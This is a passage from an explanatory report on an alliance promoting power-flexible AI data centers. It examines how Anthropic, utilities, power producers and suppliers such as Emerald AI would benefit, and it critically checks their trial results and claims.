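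Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud companies require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so an idle hour could waste money unless the supplier gives a refund. Forlini reports that computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2.6 million an hour. At that rate, stopping everything for 40 hours a year would waste roughly $100 million, less than half a percent of the annual bill. Lost sales could well cost more, but different regions have their peaks at different times, so Anthropic would hardly ever have to stop everywhere at once.

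Contract length could also matter, because it makes more sense to design a site around a tenant's willingness to pause when the tenant is staying for a long time. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites a SpaceX agreement worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, and a 20-year lease for about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky.

### Which of Anthropic's computing could pause

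Training a model is the easier work to interrupt because the software periodically saves copies of the unfinished model, and the run can resume from the latest one. But the operator should not stop thousands of chips at once. It has to lower and raise the power at a pace the utility can handle.

Most of the work of answering users can't wait, though some can, such as summarizing a batch of documents that a customer wants by the next morning. Tomás reports in *Emerald AI launches after raising $24.5M in seed funding* that, in Nvidia's view, queries from the users of a popular AI service can't be rescheduled but could go to another data center where the local grid is under less stress.

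Redirecting queries only works if the other data center has chips to spare. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it has the computing to meet. Redirected queries would therefore tend to displace other work, most obviously training. If Texas is short of power, Anthropic could pause a training run in New York and use those chips to answer the queries that Texas would have handled. Training in one region can thus make the company's other data centers more flexible, as long as the chips are suitable and the company has enough training under way.

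Anthropic already has some of the tools it would need to adjust its computing to conditions on the grid. Forlini describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns Anthropic's work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, in order to keep costs down and reduce dependence on any one supplier. To respond to the grid, Anthropic would also have to know, hour by hour, which of its suppliers' sites were under grid stress.

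The other way to cut grid demand is to generate power on site. In November 2026, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators from San Antonio-based OnePWR for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls this the largest purchase of power generation equipment by an AI company. The Better Data Center Project expects on-site gas to supply about a quarter of the power for Anthropic's contracted sites, mostly from simple turbines and engines that pollute more per unit of electricity than modern gas plants.

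Whether these generators help the grid depends on how Anthropic's partners connect them. At a site that also has a grid connection, they could take over part of the load during peak hours, which the alliance would count as flexibility. A site that runs entirely on its own gas has no grid demand to cut. On launch day, Sivaram criticized such data centers for competing with the grid for equipment. Less than two months later, Anthropic, one of the best-known members of his alliance, bought 1.7 GW of generating equipment. The purchase breaks none of the four principles, but it suggests that Anthropic is unwilling to wait for the faster connections that the alliance is asking for.

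### Verrus

Verrus is the only launch partner whose main business is developing data centers, and it plans for flexibility before construction begins. The launch list gives only its name, so its membership isn't evidence of how well its designs perform.

A conventional data center has batteries that last for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start if the grid fails. They are far too small to power the building through a hot afternoon. For a hypothetical 100 MW data center to draw 40 MW less from the grid for four hours using batteries alone, the batteries would have to deliver 160 megawatt-hours. Batteries that large need space, fire protection and suitable electrical equipment, all of which are cheaper to include in the original plans than to add later.

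The developer can also give parts of the building different levels of protection against power loss. A hall used for training might have occasional interruptions, while a hall that serves users gets full backup. With separate circuits and controls, the operator can reduce power to one hall without affecting the other.

A developer can't decide which of its tenants' jobs are urgent, but with enough battery storage it may not have to, because the building can draw less from the grid while the computers run as usual. This would suit a tenant like Anthropic, which wants all the computing it can get. It would also help the developer, because the site could open sooner and a developer can't collect much rent on a finished building that is still waiting for power. The developer would have to recover the cost of the batteries through the rent or through savings on the grid connection, and the alliance's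 fourth principle would make those savings easier to claim.

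## What role do the utilities and power producers play?

A data center needs power plants to generate its electricity and power lines to deliver it, and in much of the US different companies own the plants and the lines. National Grid, the only launch partner that is mainly a utility, owns power lines. Constellation, NRG and RWE own power plants, and AES owns both.

Exelon and Constellation illustrate the difference, because they were one company until 2022. Exelon kept the wires, in cities such as Chicago and Philadelphia, and Constellation took the power plants. Exelon was not a member of the alliance at launch, but it earns its money much as National Grid does. Regulators set a utility's prices so that it can collect roughly

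running costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × value of its investments)

A utility that only delivers power makes little or no profit on the electricity, which it usually passes on at cost. Its profit comes from the return that regulators allow on shareholders' investment, so it grows when the utility builds. If a new line costs $100 million, shareholders put up half of the money, and the regulator allows them a 10% return, the line adds $5 million to profit in the first year and a little less each year after that as it depreciates.

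A power producer sells electricity at market prices or under contracts, and keeps what is left after fuel and other costs. In PJM and several other markets, it also earns capacity payments for promising that its plants will be available when demand peaks. ERCOT has no capacity market, so a plant in Texas depends more on revenue from the few hours when electricity is scarce and prices rise sharply.

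### National Grid

National Grid delivers electricity to roughly 3 million customers in upstate New York and Massachusetts. Its New York territory runs from Lake Erie to the Adirondacks, and Utility Dive reported in spring 2026 that the area's fairly cheap, clean power and the spare connections at closed plants and factories were attracting data center developers. Micron's chip factory complex near Syracuse will be one of the largest new customers there. It could use 16.17 terawatt-hours a year by 2043, an average of about 1,850 MW, and National Grid will expand a substation and lay eight underground lines to serve it.

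Only the owner of the wires knows in detail what they can carry, so a data center can't connect without the utility's studies. National Grid set out the steps for large customers in New York in March 2026:

| Step | Who does the work | Time | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talks | National Grid | 1–3 months | Up to $30,000 |
| System impact study | New York's regional grid operator, with comments from National Grid | 6–12 months | $150,000 deposit |
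| Facility study | National Grid and any other affected owner of transmission lines | 9–15 months | $200,000–$500,000 |
| Engineering and construction | National Grid, the customer and contractors | 2 years or more | Depends on the upgrades |

The first three steps take 16 to 30 months, and construction brings the total wait to at least three years and four months. National Grid reserves no capacity during the early talks, and the results of both studies are non-binding, so its answer can change while the customer waits. The outline describes only one track, with no shorter one for customers that offer to curtail their power use.

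Some founding members expect much faster connections than this. Marc Spieler, who leads Nvidia's energy business, said in March that developers who offer flexibility at peak demand may get connected almost immediately (Blum, 2026, *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*). In National Grid's New York territory, a flexible customer might avoid some of the construction but, under the current process, would still have to wait for the studies.

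National Grid is trying to shorten the wait. In March 2026 it agreed to use software from GridCARE, a company outside the alliance, to search for conditions in which the grid has spare capacity. The two companies said this could cut the wait from several years to "as little as six to 12 months", which is less time than the first three steps alone take. They named no customer that had benefited. Steve Smith, National Grid's chief strategy officer, called spare capacity the "fastest and least expensive way" to add load, which is close to the alliance's argument. National Grid had also arranged a UK trial of Emerald AI's software in 2025.

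A flexible data center also needs someone to tell it when to cut its power use. The regional grid operator can see a shortage across the whole system, but an overloaded transformer in one town may show up only in the utility's control room. The utility would send an instruction with the size and start time of the cut, the data center would lower its demand, and the utility would check the meter. The utility would also have to tell the data center when the emergency was over and how fast to raise its demand again.

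Finally, the utility writes the tariff, its published list of prices and terms, which a regulator has to approve. A tariff that rewarded flexibility would have to specify how much notice the customer gets, how long a cut can last, how many hours of cuts the utility can request each year, the penalty for failing to deliver, and what the customer gets in return.

National Grid has some experience of this in upstate New York, where it is looking for "non-wires alternatives", such as batteries or demand cuts, that let it put off a grid upgrade. It defines two services for these projects, one in real time and one on a schedule, and uses a standard contract to avoid negotiating each project separately. This arrangement is for buying help with the existing grid, but a data center in the queue mostly wants an earlier connection date. Sivaram credits Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned California utility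 that was not a launch member, with the country's first interconnection program for flexible loads.

### AES and its new owners

AES owns wind, solar, battery and gas plants in the US and abroad, and sells much of their output under long-term contracts. Its data center customers include Meta, which agreed in 2025 to buy the output of 650 MW of AES solar projects in Texas and Kansas. AES and Siemens founded Fluence, another launch partner.

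AES's two utilities, AES Indiana and AES Ohio, serve the areas around Indianapolis and Dayton. AES Indiana owns power plants as well as power lines, so only in its territory could AES supply a data center with the grid connection, the signal to reduce power use and the electricity itself. Ohio law separates the utility from power generation.

AES changed owners less than three months after the launch. On 2 December 2026, AES (2026) announced that a group led by Global Infrastructure Partners, part of the investment firm BlackRock, and the Swedish investor EQT had completed its takeover of the company. The deal values AES at about $35.1 billion including debt, according to secwatch.observer's *AES completes $35.1B GIP/EQT take-private; Falú named CEO, Gluski chairman* (2026). Shareholders received $15 a share, a total of $10.7 billion. Ricardo Falú became chief executive, and his predecessor,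 Andrés Gluski, became chairman.

AES Indiana and AES Ohio will stay locally managed, regulated utilities after the takeover, and AES expects no effect on their customers' rates. Outsiders may learn less about AES, including its data center contracts, because its shares have stopped trading in New York and it plans to end its registration with the US securities regulator.

### How much of the grid the members' wires cover

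National Grid and AES's two utilities together serve about 4 million of the roughly 160 million electricity customers in the US, or about 2.5%. National Grid has about 3 million of those customers and AES about 1 million. Customer count is a crude measure, because a 500 MW data center and a small apartment each count as one. But the members' utilities also serve only parts of four states. No member owns a utility in Texas or in Virginia, which is the largest data center market in the country and where AES has its head office.

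Constellation, NRG and RWE can sell electricity to a data center in the territory of a utility outside the alliance, but they can't approve the data center's grid connection, so any deal they offer there depends on that utility.

### What Constellation can sell to a data center

Constellation owns about 55 GW of power plants, including about 22 GW of nuclear, according to Utility Dive's *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers* (2026). Most of the nuclear plants are in the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic. Constellation gained a large gas fleet, much of it in Texas and California, when it bought the producer Calpine. It had to sell some plants to settle with the Department of Justice over that purchase, and it expects the sales to bring in about $5.9 billion.

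Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors in August 2026 that the grid has significant spare capacity in more than 99% of hours. He would cover the remaining hours, up to 88 a year, with batteries, demand response and plants that run only at the peak, and use Constellation's existing fleet for the rest of the year. By November the company was offering this as a package. Martucci (2026) describes it in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* as existing plants paired with added batteries, generation and demand response.

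Dominguez has a commercial reason to emphasize existing plants. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge calls on planned data centers to supply their own new generation, but his company already has 55 GW of capacity and would rather sell power from that. He argues that the country can't wait for new plants before connecting any data centers. That is plausible for most of the year, but at peak demand it works only if someone cuts demand or adds supply, because the existing plants are already serving other customers.

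Its contracts so far take several forms:

- **A restarted reactor.** Constellation is reopening Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, under a deal with Microsoft. The unit will produce 835 MW.
- **More output from running reactors.** Utility Dive reports plans for 900 MW of such increases at three other nuclear plants.
- **Sites beside gas plants.** In 2026 Constellation signed a 380 MW agreement with the data center company CyrusOne for a site next to its Freestone plant in Texas. The developer gets land, power and a grid connection in one deal.

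Constellation puts its total for CyrusOne at more than 1,100 MW, which seems to include a second phase at Freestone. The 380 MW first phase and an earlier 400 MW at another Texas plant come to only 780 MW. The second phase is another 380 MW, and the Freestone County Times describes it as an exclusive agreement on top of the other two.

A producer that sells electricity at retail can also offer the flexibility of its other customers. In 2025 Constellation started a demand response program in PJM with the software company GridBeyond. Business customers in the program can earn money by cutting their use at peak times. Constellation's chief commercial officer, Jim McHugh, has told investors that the company is working toward about 1,000 MW of demand response deals, which he compared to the output of a full nuclear unit.

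Dominguez told investors that he didn't expect data centers ever to be able to turn their whole demand up and down on request, according to Utility Dive. He wants to pay others to cut their demand or run their backup generators in the key hours so that data centers can keep computing. His view is more cautious than much of what the founders say, and it fits the finding by Johnson and colleagues that the worst hours require cuts of more than 90%.

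It's unclear whether a data center with such a contract would count as flexible under the alliance's principles. A factory that cuts 100 MW helps as much as a data center that does if the whole region is short of power plants, but a factory 200 miles away may not help at all if the problem is one overloaded line next to the data center. A utility would have to check the factory's location before giving the data center a faster connection.

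Constellation's publicity for the 2025 program also makes flexibility look easier than it is. Citing the Duke University study by Norris and colleagues, Constellation wrote that the US could absorb 76 GW of new demand if large users cut their energy use by 0.25%, with an average curtailment of "just 1.7 hours per year". The two numbers can't both be right, because cutting a year's energy use by 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours. In the study, 1.7 hours is the average length of a single curtailment, not the yearly total.

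### NRG and RWE

NRG, based in Houston, sells electricity to millions of homes and businesses, especially in Texas. In May 2025 it agreed to buy 18 gas plants from LS Power, a private power company, for about $12 billion including debt. The plants total about 13 GW and would roughly double NRG's fleet. The deal also included CPower, a demand response aggregator that belonged to the older Advanced Energy Management Alliance in 2019.

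NRG has its own reason to want lower peak demand because it sells electricity to retail customers. Suppose it has promised a customer electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour and the market price jumps to $2,000. If NRG has to buy that power, it loses $1,920 on each megawatt-hour, so it would be better off paying the customer a few hundred dollars to use one less. If its own plants are running, it can sell the saved electricity to someone else at the high price.

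The German company RWE has about 10 GW of wind, solar and battery projects in the US, after buying the renewable energy business of the New York utility Con Edison in 2023. It can't increase its wind output on a hot, still afternoon, but its batteries could cover part of a data center's demand for a few hours. A data center that moved computing to a windy night would buy electricity when it is plentiful and cheap.

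Neither company seems to have explained publicly why it joined. Harder and Stan only name them, so these motives are inferences from how the two businesses work.

### Does a utility lose money by putting off new wires?

A utility earns a return on what it builds, so in principle it has a reason to build more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Exelon's $41.7 billion investment plan rests partly on about 11 GW of likely data center demand, and gives this as the reason management now expects growth near the top of its 5% to 7% target. Investors evidently like a utility that builds for data centers. These figures don't show how much of the plan would disappear if those data centers were flexible, since a utility also spends heavily on replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage.

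GridCARE estimates in a study that a hypothetical 1 GW data center with modest flexibility could free more than $1.35 billion of a mid-sized utility's capital, or else lower costs for all types of customer by 5%. GridCARE sells the software that finds this capacity. On the same assumptions as the $100 million line above, investing $1.35 billion would bring the utility's shareholders about $67 million in the first year. They would forgo that return if the utility deferred the investment and had nothing else to spend the money on.

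A utility that already has more projects than it can finance may be happy to postpone one, particularly if borrowing is getting more expensive. Two of Exelon's utilities had their credit ratings cut in the third quarter of 2026.

The loss may also be small where the customer pays for the upgrade. National Grid's New York process requires a large customer to contribute to the cost of construction, and regulators generally don't let a utility earn a return on equipment that a customer has paid for. If a flexible data center avoids the need for a $50 million substation that the customer would have paid for, the customer saves the money and National Grid's shareholders lose almost nothing. They have more at stake in the large shared lines that all customers pay for.

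A utility's gain from connecting a customer earlier is uncertain. Sivaram calls flexible data centers "anchor customers", whose payments could fund upgrades and hold down rates for everyone else. He also cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that rates fall by about 3.4% for each 10% increase in grid use. Those savings go first to customers. New York and Massachusetts both have a rule called decoupling. For most types of customer, the regulator sets a utility's revenue in advance, and the utility returns any surplus through lower rates. National Grid may therefore profit little from selling more electricity over the same wires. Its benefit would be indirect, since a regulator is more likely to approve other investments when bills are falling.

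A utility has only a weak financial reason to offer data centers the faster route unless it shares in the savings from avoiding an upgrade. Regulators could change this by letting it keep part of those savings.

### Does a producer lose money when demand falls at the peak?

The result depends on how many hours its plants run. Take a 1,000 MW plant, and suppose that flexible data centers replace inflexible ones that would have been running at the peak. The price in the 40 peak hours is $700 per megawatt-hour lower as a result, and the plant loses $28 million. If more data centers can connect in this way, they raise demand for the rest of the year. A nuclear plant that runs through the other 8,720 hours would make up the loss if the average price in those hours rose by a little over $3. A gas plant that runs only at the peak would lose the $28 million and get nothing back. (All of these prices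 are invented, and the example leaves out capacity payments, which would probably fall too.)

A nuclear plant already runs nearly all the time, so it gains from higher prices rather than from selling much more electricity. A gas plant that is idle half the year can gain by running more. Constellation owns both, which may explain why Dominguez is so relaxed about peak demand.

There is some evidence for the loss. Dominguez told investors in August that wholesale prices in ERCOT were low because batteries and other resources had arrived before the data centers they were meant to serve. Lowering demand in tight hours affects prices in much the same way as adding supply. The power plant owners who opposed demand response in 2014 also expected it to cost them money.

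The evidence for the gain is mostly about expectations. Dominguez predicts that Texas prices will recover as data centers start up, but they haven't yet. LS Power's agreement to pay Constellation $860 million for the 606 MW Brazos Valley gas plant in Texas is a better sign. Constellation's chief financial officer, Shane Smith, said the bidding reflected the potential for such plants to run more, though he was speaking as the seller.

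A producer would benefit most if data centers connected immediately and never curtailed, because that would raise prices in every hour, including the peak. Where the grid has no room for that, the choice is between a flexible customer soon and an inflexible one years later. In August 2026, for example, several of Constellation's data center projects were waiting because Texas had paused Batch Zero, its new process for studying large connections together, while the state collected information on requests totaling about 474 GW.

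## What role do the suppliers of software, batteries, finance and policy advice play?

The other 12 members are Emerald AI and 11 launch partners. Most sell something that a flexible data center would need, or that a utility would need before relying on one. Emerald AI has the fullest public record because it has published technical papers on its trials with partners such as Nvidia and National Grid.

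### How Emerald AI's software responds to a utility

Most software that saves power in data centers adjusts the cooling and leaves the computing alone, as Dina (2026), in *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, points out. Emerald AI's product, Conductor, changes the computing. It works in roughly five steps:

1. **Take the request.** The utility specifies the size of the cut, when it starts, how long it lasts, and how fast demand should fall and later rise again. It may give several minutes' notice or none.
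2. **Rank the jobs.** Each job already has a label showing how much delay its user will accept, so nobody has to call customers on a hot afternoon.
3. **Predict the effects.** A model estimates how much power each job would save, and how much speed it would lose, under different limits.
4. **Slow, pause or move work.** Conductor picks a combination that reaches the target and keeps every job within its limit.
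5. **Measure and correct.** It compares power readings with the target, adjusts the jobs, and brings them back gradually at the end.

For a trial in Phoenix, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, sorted jobs into four tiers:

| Tier | Largest slowdown allowed, averaged over three to six hours |
|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | 10% |
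| Flex 2 | 25% |
| Flex 3 | 50% |

Conductor can slow a job at a single site by capping the chips' power, pausing the job, or running it on fewer chips. Capping takes effect almost at once. Pausing a training job or moving it to fewer chips takes a little longer because the software must first save a copy of the unfinished model.

It also has to decide which jobs to slow down. A "greedy" setting starts with the most flexible jobs to disturb as few as possible, while a "fair" setting spreads the slowdown across all jobs in proportion to their tiers. Colangelo and colleagues got the best compromise from the fair setting with a mix of capping and pausing.

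The mix of jobs limits what any of this can achieve. One of the mixes in Phoenix filled 32 machines of eight chips each: 14 machines ran Flex 0 jobs, four ran Flex 2 and 14 ran Flex 3. Suppose that every machine uses the same power and that power falls exactly in line with speed. The largest total cut the tiers allow is then

(4 × 25% + 14 × 50%) ÷ 32 = 25%

which is exactly what the utilities in the trial asked for. In practice there was some slack, because a capped chip usually loses power faster than it loses speed. But a data center that did nothing except answer live queries, all of them in Flex 0, could not have cut its computing at that site at all.

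For that reason Conductor doesn't rely only on computing. Sivaram told Blum that it can also "recruit" a battery or backup generator at the site.

### The Phoenix trial

The first field trial took place in Phoenix in May 2025, on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the conditions. Over 15 minutes, the cluster had to reduce its power use to 25% below its average level, then hold it there for three hours. It then had to ramp back up over another 15 minutes without exceeding its earlier level. Utilities care about that last condition because demand can jump if every paused job restarts at once.

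Conductor met the conditions on 1 May, at Arizona Public Service's peak, by pausing some jobs and moving others to fewer chips. It met them again on 3 May, at Salt River Project's peak, by capping and pausing jobs. Colangelo and colleagues also replayed a California emergency from August 2020, with a 15% cut followed by a further 10%. In all, they ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs, and report that every experiment reached its power target and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed.

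The cluster was small. Its 256 chips are each rated at about 400 watts, so together they could draw roughly 0.1 MW. A 25% cut would save at most 26 kilowatts (kW), about what eight or nine home air conditioners use. The team measured power at the chips, which leaves out the cooling and network equipment that a utility's meter would include.

The jobs were realistic, but Emerald AI designed them for the study with help from Databricks, and the team had measured how each one behaved before the events began. Ten of the 15 authors worked for Emerald AI, and the others for Nvidia, Salt River Project and EPRI. The journal *Nature Energy* later published a version of the study.

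### The London trial

The London trial was a harder test of the software. For five days in December 2025, Conductor ran a cluster of 96 newer Nvidia chips at a data center belonging to the cloud company Nebius. The cluster drew 130 kW, about as much as 400 British households. A scheduler started jobs at random, most of them fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use). Conductor had no advance information about the jobs, so it had to learn during the trial how each kind used power.

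EPRI and National Grid's British transmission business sent 22 requests through an online form, some with no warning. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) divides these into more than 200 separate power targets and reports that the cluster met all of them. National Grid's press release about the trial, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, calls the targets 200 "grid events", which makes it sound as though the trial had about nine times as many requests as it did.

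The headline result, a cut in power of more than a third in under a minute, also comes from the press release. In the technical account, the cluster responded to two surprise requests with similar cuts, one of 30% within 40 seconds and one of 40% in roughly a minute. A separate passage gives 70 seconds for the slower of two immediate cuts. If that was the 40% cut and power fell steadily, it would have been down by a third after about 58 seconds, so the headline result is probably correct by a narrow margin.

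The 30% cut imitated a real failure in Britain in August 2019. After a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas plant together lost 1.38 GW within seconds, and automatic protection disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The partners compare the cluster's speed with that of industrial batteries, but a grid battery can respond in under a second. A cut that takes 40 seconds is too slow for the first moments of such a failure. It would still help with the aftermath, and with an overloaded power line, which usually takes minutes to overheat.

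Software sustained cuts in power use for longer than a typical battery can run. The partners asked for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours, and estimated that a typical battery lasts two to four hours. In one test of about ten hours, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed while the rest waited for the night.

National Grid expects more than 6 GW of data centers on the British grid by 2030 and suggests that they could free up over 2 GW when needed. That estimate multiplies the result from one cluster by about 46,000 and assumes that future data centers will run a similar share of work that can be delayed. National Grid has invested in Emerald AI through its venture arm, so it is not a neutral customer.

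### Moving queries from Virginia to Illinois

Answering users who are waiting is the hardest kind of computing to postpone, and the Phoenix and London tests did not include it. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* describes a test in which Emerald AI and its partners moved this work between two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and the other in Chicago. Each cluster had 80 Nvidia chips and drew 60 kW.

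The team lowered the power limit in Ashburn over 15 minutes and kept it down for three hours. A program that sends each query to whichever cluster will answer faster then began sending more queries to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the wait for the first word of an answer grew by about 30 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice. Delays in Chicago spiked briefly, until its software switched on more chips.

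About 10% of the traffic moved. A benchmarking program generated the queries, although the paper's summary describes them as live traffic. The test also depended on Chicago having spare chips, which Anthropic may not have because it is short of computing capacity.

### From small clusters to Aurora

*Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) lists five demonstrations, in Arizona, Illinois, Virginia, Oregon and London, and describes them as running on "live commercial load". This overstates the Phoenix and London tests, where the teams had selected the jobs, and the Ashburn test, which used artificial queries.

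By August 2026 Emerald AI had also moved beyond clusters. SiliconANGLE reports that a California data center "flexed its entire load" during peak demand. This presumably means the software controlled the whole building's load, since switching it all off would be a much bigger claim. The site may be the Nvidia data center in Santa Clara where, according to Nvidia, Emerald AI ran a pilot with Silicon Valley Power. Neither account gives the megawatts, so it's hard to tell how big a step this was.

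More is known about the planned Aurora site in Manassas, Virginia. Axios' *Nvidia backs new data center to reduce electricity spikes* (2025) gives its floor area as about 815,000 square feet and describes it as the first commercial rollout of Emerald AI's software, though the California site seems to have been earlier. At 96 MW, Aurora would draw about 740 times as much power as the London cluster, and a 25% cut would reduce its demand on the grid by 24 MW.

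Aurora is behind schedule. When the partners announced it in October 2025, they planned to open it in the first half of 2026, according to Latitude Media's *How the world's first flexible AI factory will work*. Blum reported in March that it would open later in the year. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that it has opened, so the site hasn't yet produced any evidence.

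When Aurora opens, it will test problems that the small clusters avoided, mainly cooling. A large building has pumps, fans and chillers that take time to respond when the chips' power use changes, and Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius expect coordinating this equipment across thousands of chips to be harder. They also admit that "130 kW is a pilot". Aurora's design follows the "connect and manage" approach, in which a data center connects before the utility has finished upgrading its lines and cuts its demand whenever the existing lines lack capacity.

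The largest cut in the published trials was 40%, but most regions in the model by Johnson and colleagues needed a cut of 90% or more in their worst hour. Conductor can slow or pause far more work than it did in London if the owner allows it, but only some jobs are flexible.

If regulators adopted the alliance's rules, Emerald AI would sell its existing product, Conductor, to data center owners who want the faster connection and to utilities that need proof that a data center cut its demand. SiliconANGLE reports that one utility, Silicon Valley Power, has already worked with Emerald AI to set up a connection program for flexible customers. For Britain, Emerald AI and its London partners have asked for more, including payments for data centers that cut their demand and lower grid charges for those that shift it.

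### Camus, Encoord and GridUnity: working out who can connect

A utility can't offer a flexible connection until it knows how often it would need the flexibility. To find out, the planner has to add the new data center to a forecast for every hour of the year, not just the annual peak, and calculate the power on every line. The planner then has to repeat this with each important line or power plant out of service. Checking 200 such failures across 8,760 hours takes about 1.75 million calculations for one site.

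Encoord sells software for this kind of simulation. Its program, SAInt, can model electricity and gas networks together. That is useful for a data center that plans to run gas generators when demand peaks, because on a very cold morning gas and grid power may run short at the same time.

Camus works mainly with utilities on their local grids. Its software combines data from meters and equipment to show where the grid has spare capacity, and can use this to calculate a power limit for a particular customer. For example, a data center might be allowed to draw 500 MW on most days but only 350 MW between 4 and 8 p.m. on a particular day.

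In December 2025 the two companies published a study of flexible connections with Princeton University's ZERO Lab, an energy research group. They modeled hourly flows on the transmission lines for six possible large data center sites in PJM's territory and, separately, the power plants the region would need. The lines could serve the sites in more than 99% of hours. They concluded that a data center could open three to five years sooner if it accepted a flexible connection and arranged its own capacity for the remaining hours, using batteries, generators or other customers' demand cuts.

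This analysis is closer to a real connection decision than the national estimates of how much flexible demand the grid could take, because it includes individual power lines. But it covers only six sites, and a data center on the wrong side of one weak line could get a quite different result. The three to five years is the difference between two modeled schedules, and nobody has yet tested it by opening a data center early at one of the sites. Camus and Encoord, unlike Princeton's researchers, sell tools that a utility would want for flexible connections, so they have an obvious interest in the result.

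GridUnity handles the paperwork around these studies. Utilities and grid operators use its software to receive connection requests, check that they are complete, and track each one through studies and agreements. Managing a queue of hundreds of gigawatts is partly an administrative problem. Developers often request power at several sites and build at only one, so planners have to keep revising the studies as developers withdraw requests.

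A faster route for flexible customers would give GridUnity more to sell, because the utility would need a second queue with its own forms and deadlines. It would also need a permanent record of what each data center had promised, so that a 2027 promise to cut 150 MW, for example, could still be found if the site changed hands in 2031.

### Splight: running power lines closer to their limits

Splight's software works on existing grids, using the spare capacity that operators keep on transmission lines in case something breaks.

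When two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, the operator normally limits the pair to 500 MW in total, so that either line can carry all of the power without overheating if the other fails. Half of the combined capacity therefore sits unused nearly all the time.

The operator could send 700 MW through the pair of lines if it could be sure that 200 MW would be removed soon after one failed. Wires heat up slowly enough to leave a few minutes for this. Splight's software monitors the lines and signals generators or batteries to adjust when a line fails. It started in Chile, where solar farms in the northern desert often produce more than the lines to the south can carry.

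A flexible data center could do the same job at the other end of the line by using 200 MW less. A cut like the one in London would be fast enough for many lines. But grid operators are understandably cautious about such schemes, because other customers' supply would depend on a signal reaching the data center and the software responding correctly every time. If operators allowed these schemes for data centers, Splight could sell the control system, and a data center might connect without waiting for a third line.

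### Voltus: paying others to use less

Voltus lets a data center keep computing while other customers reduce their electricity use. In 2025 it began offering developers "Bring Your Own Capacity". Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which prepares sites for data centers, was an early partner. The developer pays, Voltus signs up businesses and households near the site or in the same power market, and their combined reduction counts toward the capacity the data center needs.

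If each household's smart thermostat saves one kilowatt on a hot afternoon, Voltus needs 100,000 households to cut demand by 100 MW. If only four in five respond, it has to sign up 125,000. A few factories or warehouses may be quicker to recruit, but each one that fails to respond leaves a larger shortfall.

Cuts in household consumption are harder to measure than a battery's output, because nobody can meter electricity that wasn't used. The aggregator and the grid operator instead compare the household's consumption with a baseline, an estimate of what it would have used otherwise. If the baseline is bad, a household can get credit for being away on holiday. The same problem affects data centers that promise a percentage cut, as in Phoenix. A fixed ceiling, such as "no more than 350 MW after four o'clock", avoids the problem because the utility can check it by reading the meter.

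Like Constellation, Voltus would benefit if the alliance's common standards let a data center meet its obligation with reductions elsewhere. If they don't, Voltus's product would be much less useful for connecting to the grid, although customers could still use it to meet capacity requirements.

### Fluence and Calibrant Energy: batteries on the site

Fluence supplies large battery systems and the software that runs them. One of its best-known projects is the Alamitos battery in Long Beach, California, which it built for AES. The battery can deliver 100 MW for four hours.

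The hypothetical 500 MW data center had to cut 400 MW for 40 hours a year. If those hours came as eight afternoons of five hours each, covering the cut with batteries alone would take 2,000 megawatt-hours per afternoon, as much as five Alamitos plants hold. The batteries would then have to recharge overnight, adding to the data center's normal demand. The grid might not have room for that during a long cold spell, when demand stays high through the night.

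Five such battery plants would cost $500 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia estimates that a data center requires more than $20 billion of investment per gigawatt, so a 500 MW data center would cost over $10 billion and the batteries would add about 5%. An owner could spend less on batteries by letting software pause some of the computing and using batteries for the rest.

Batteries also smooth out the sudden swings in power demand that can occur when thousands of chips start or finish a training step together. Parker includes better "ramping capability" among the benefits that should count when utilities divide up connection costs. If regulators agreed, Fluence could tell a customer that a smaller connection bill would cover part of the battery's cost.

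Calibrant Energy develops and operates batteries and other energy systems at the sites of customers who would rather not buy or run the equipment themselves. In 2025 it announced a battery with the developer Aligned Data Centers for a campus in the Pacific Northwest. The battery would deliver 31 MW for two hours, and the companies said it would let the campus start up years earlier than if it waited for the utility's upgrades.

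This is a small version of the alliance's bargain, agreed with one utility before the alliance existed. But a two-hour battery cannot help if a heat wave strains the grid for longer. A battery that meets one utility's requirements may also be too small for another's, so each site currently needs its own design and negotiation. With common rules, Calibrant would know in advance how many hours a battery had to cover.

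### Analog Devices: the parts inside

Analog Devices makes components for many of these systems. Its chips measure current and voltage in electricity meters, monitor the cells in large batteries, and convert power from one voltage to another. A promise to cut demand depends on accurate measurement, since a 1% error on a 500 MW site is 5 MW, more than many small towns use.

Analog Devices also has business with Nvidia that doesn't depend on grid rules. Nvidia wants future data centers to distribute power to the racks at 800 volts, up from about 54, and has named Analog Devices among the chip companies supporting the change. Current is power divided by voltage, so a rack that uses 1 MW would need about 18,500 amps at 54 volts and 1,250 at 800. Lower current allows thinner copper and wastes less energy as heat.

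Analog Devices would sell more parts if flexible data centers needed more meters and batteries. It would also sell more if data centers were built faster, flexible or not, so it probably has less interest in the details of the rules than Emerald AI or Calibrant does.

### Generate Capital: the money

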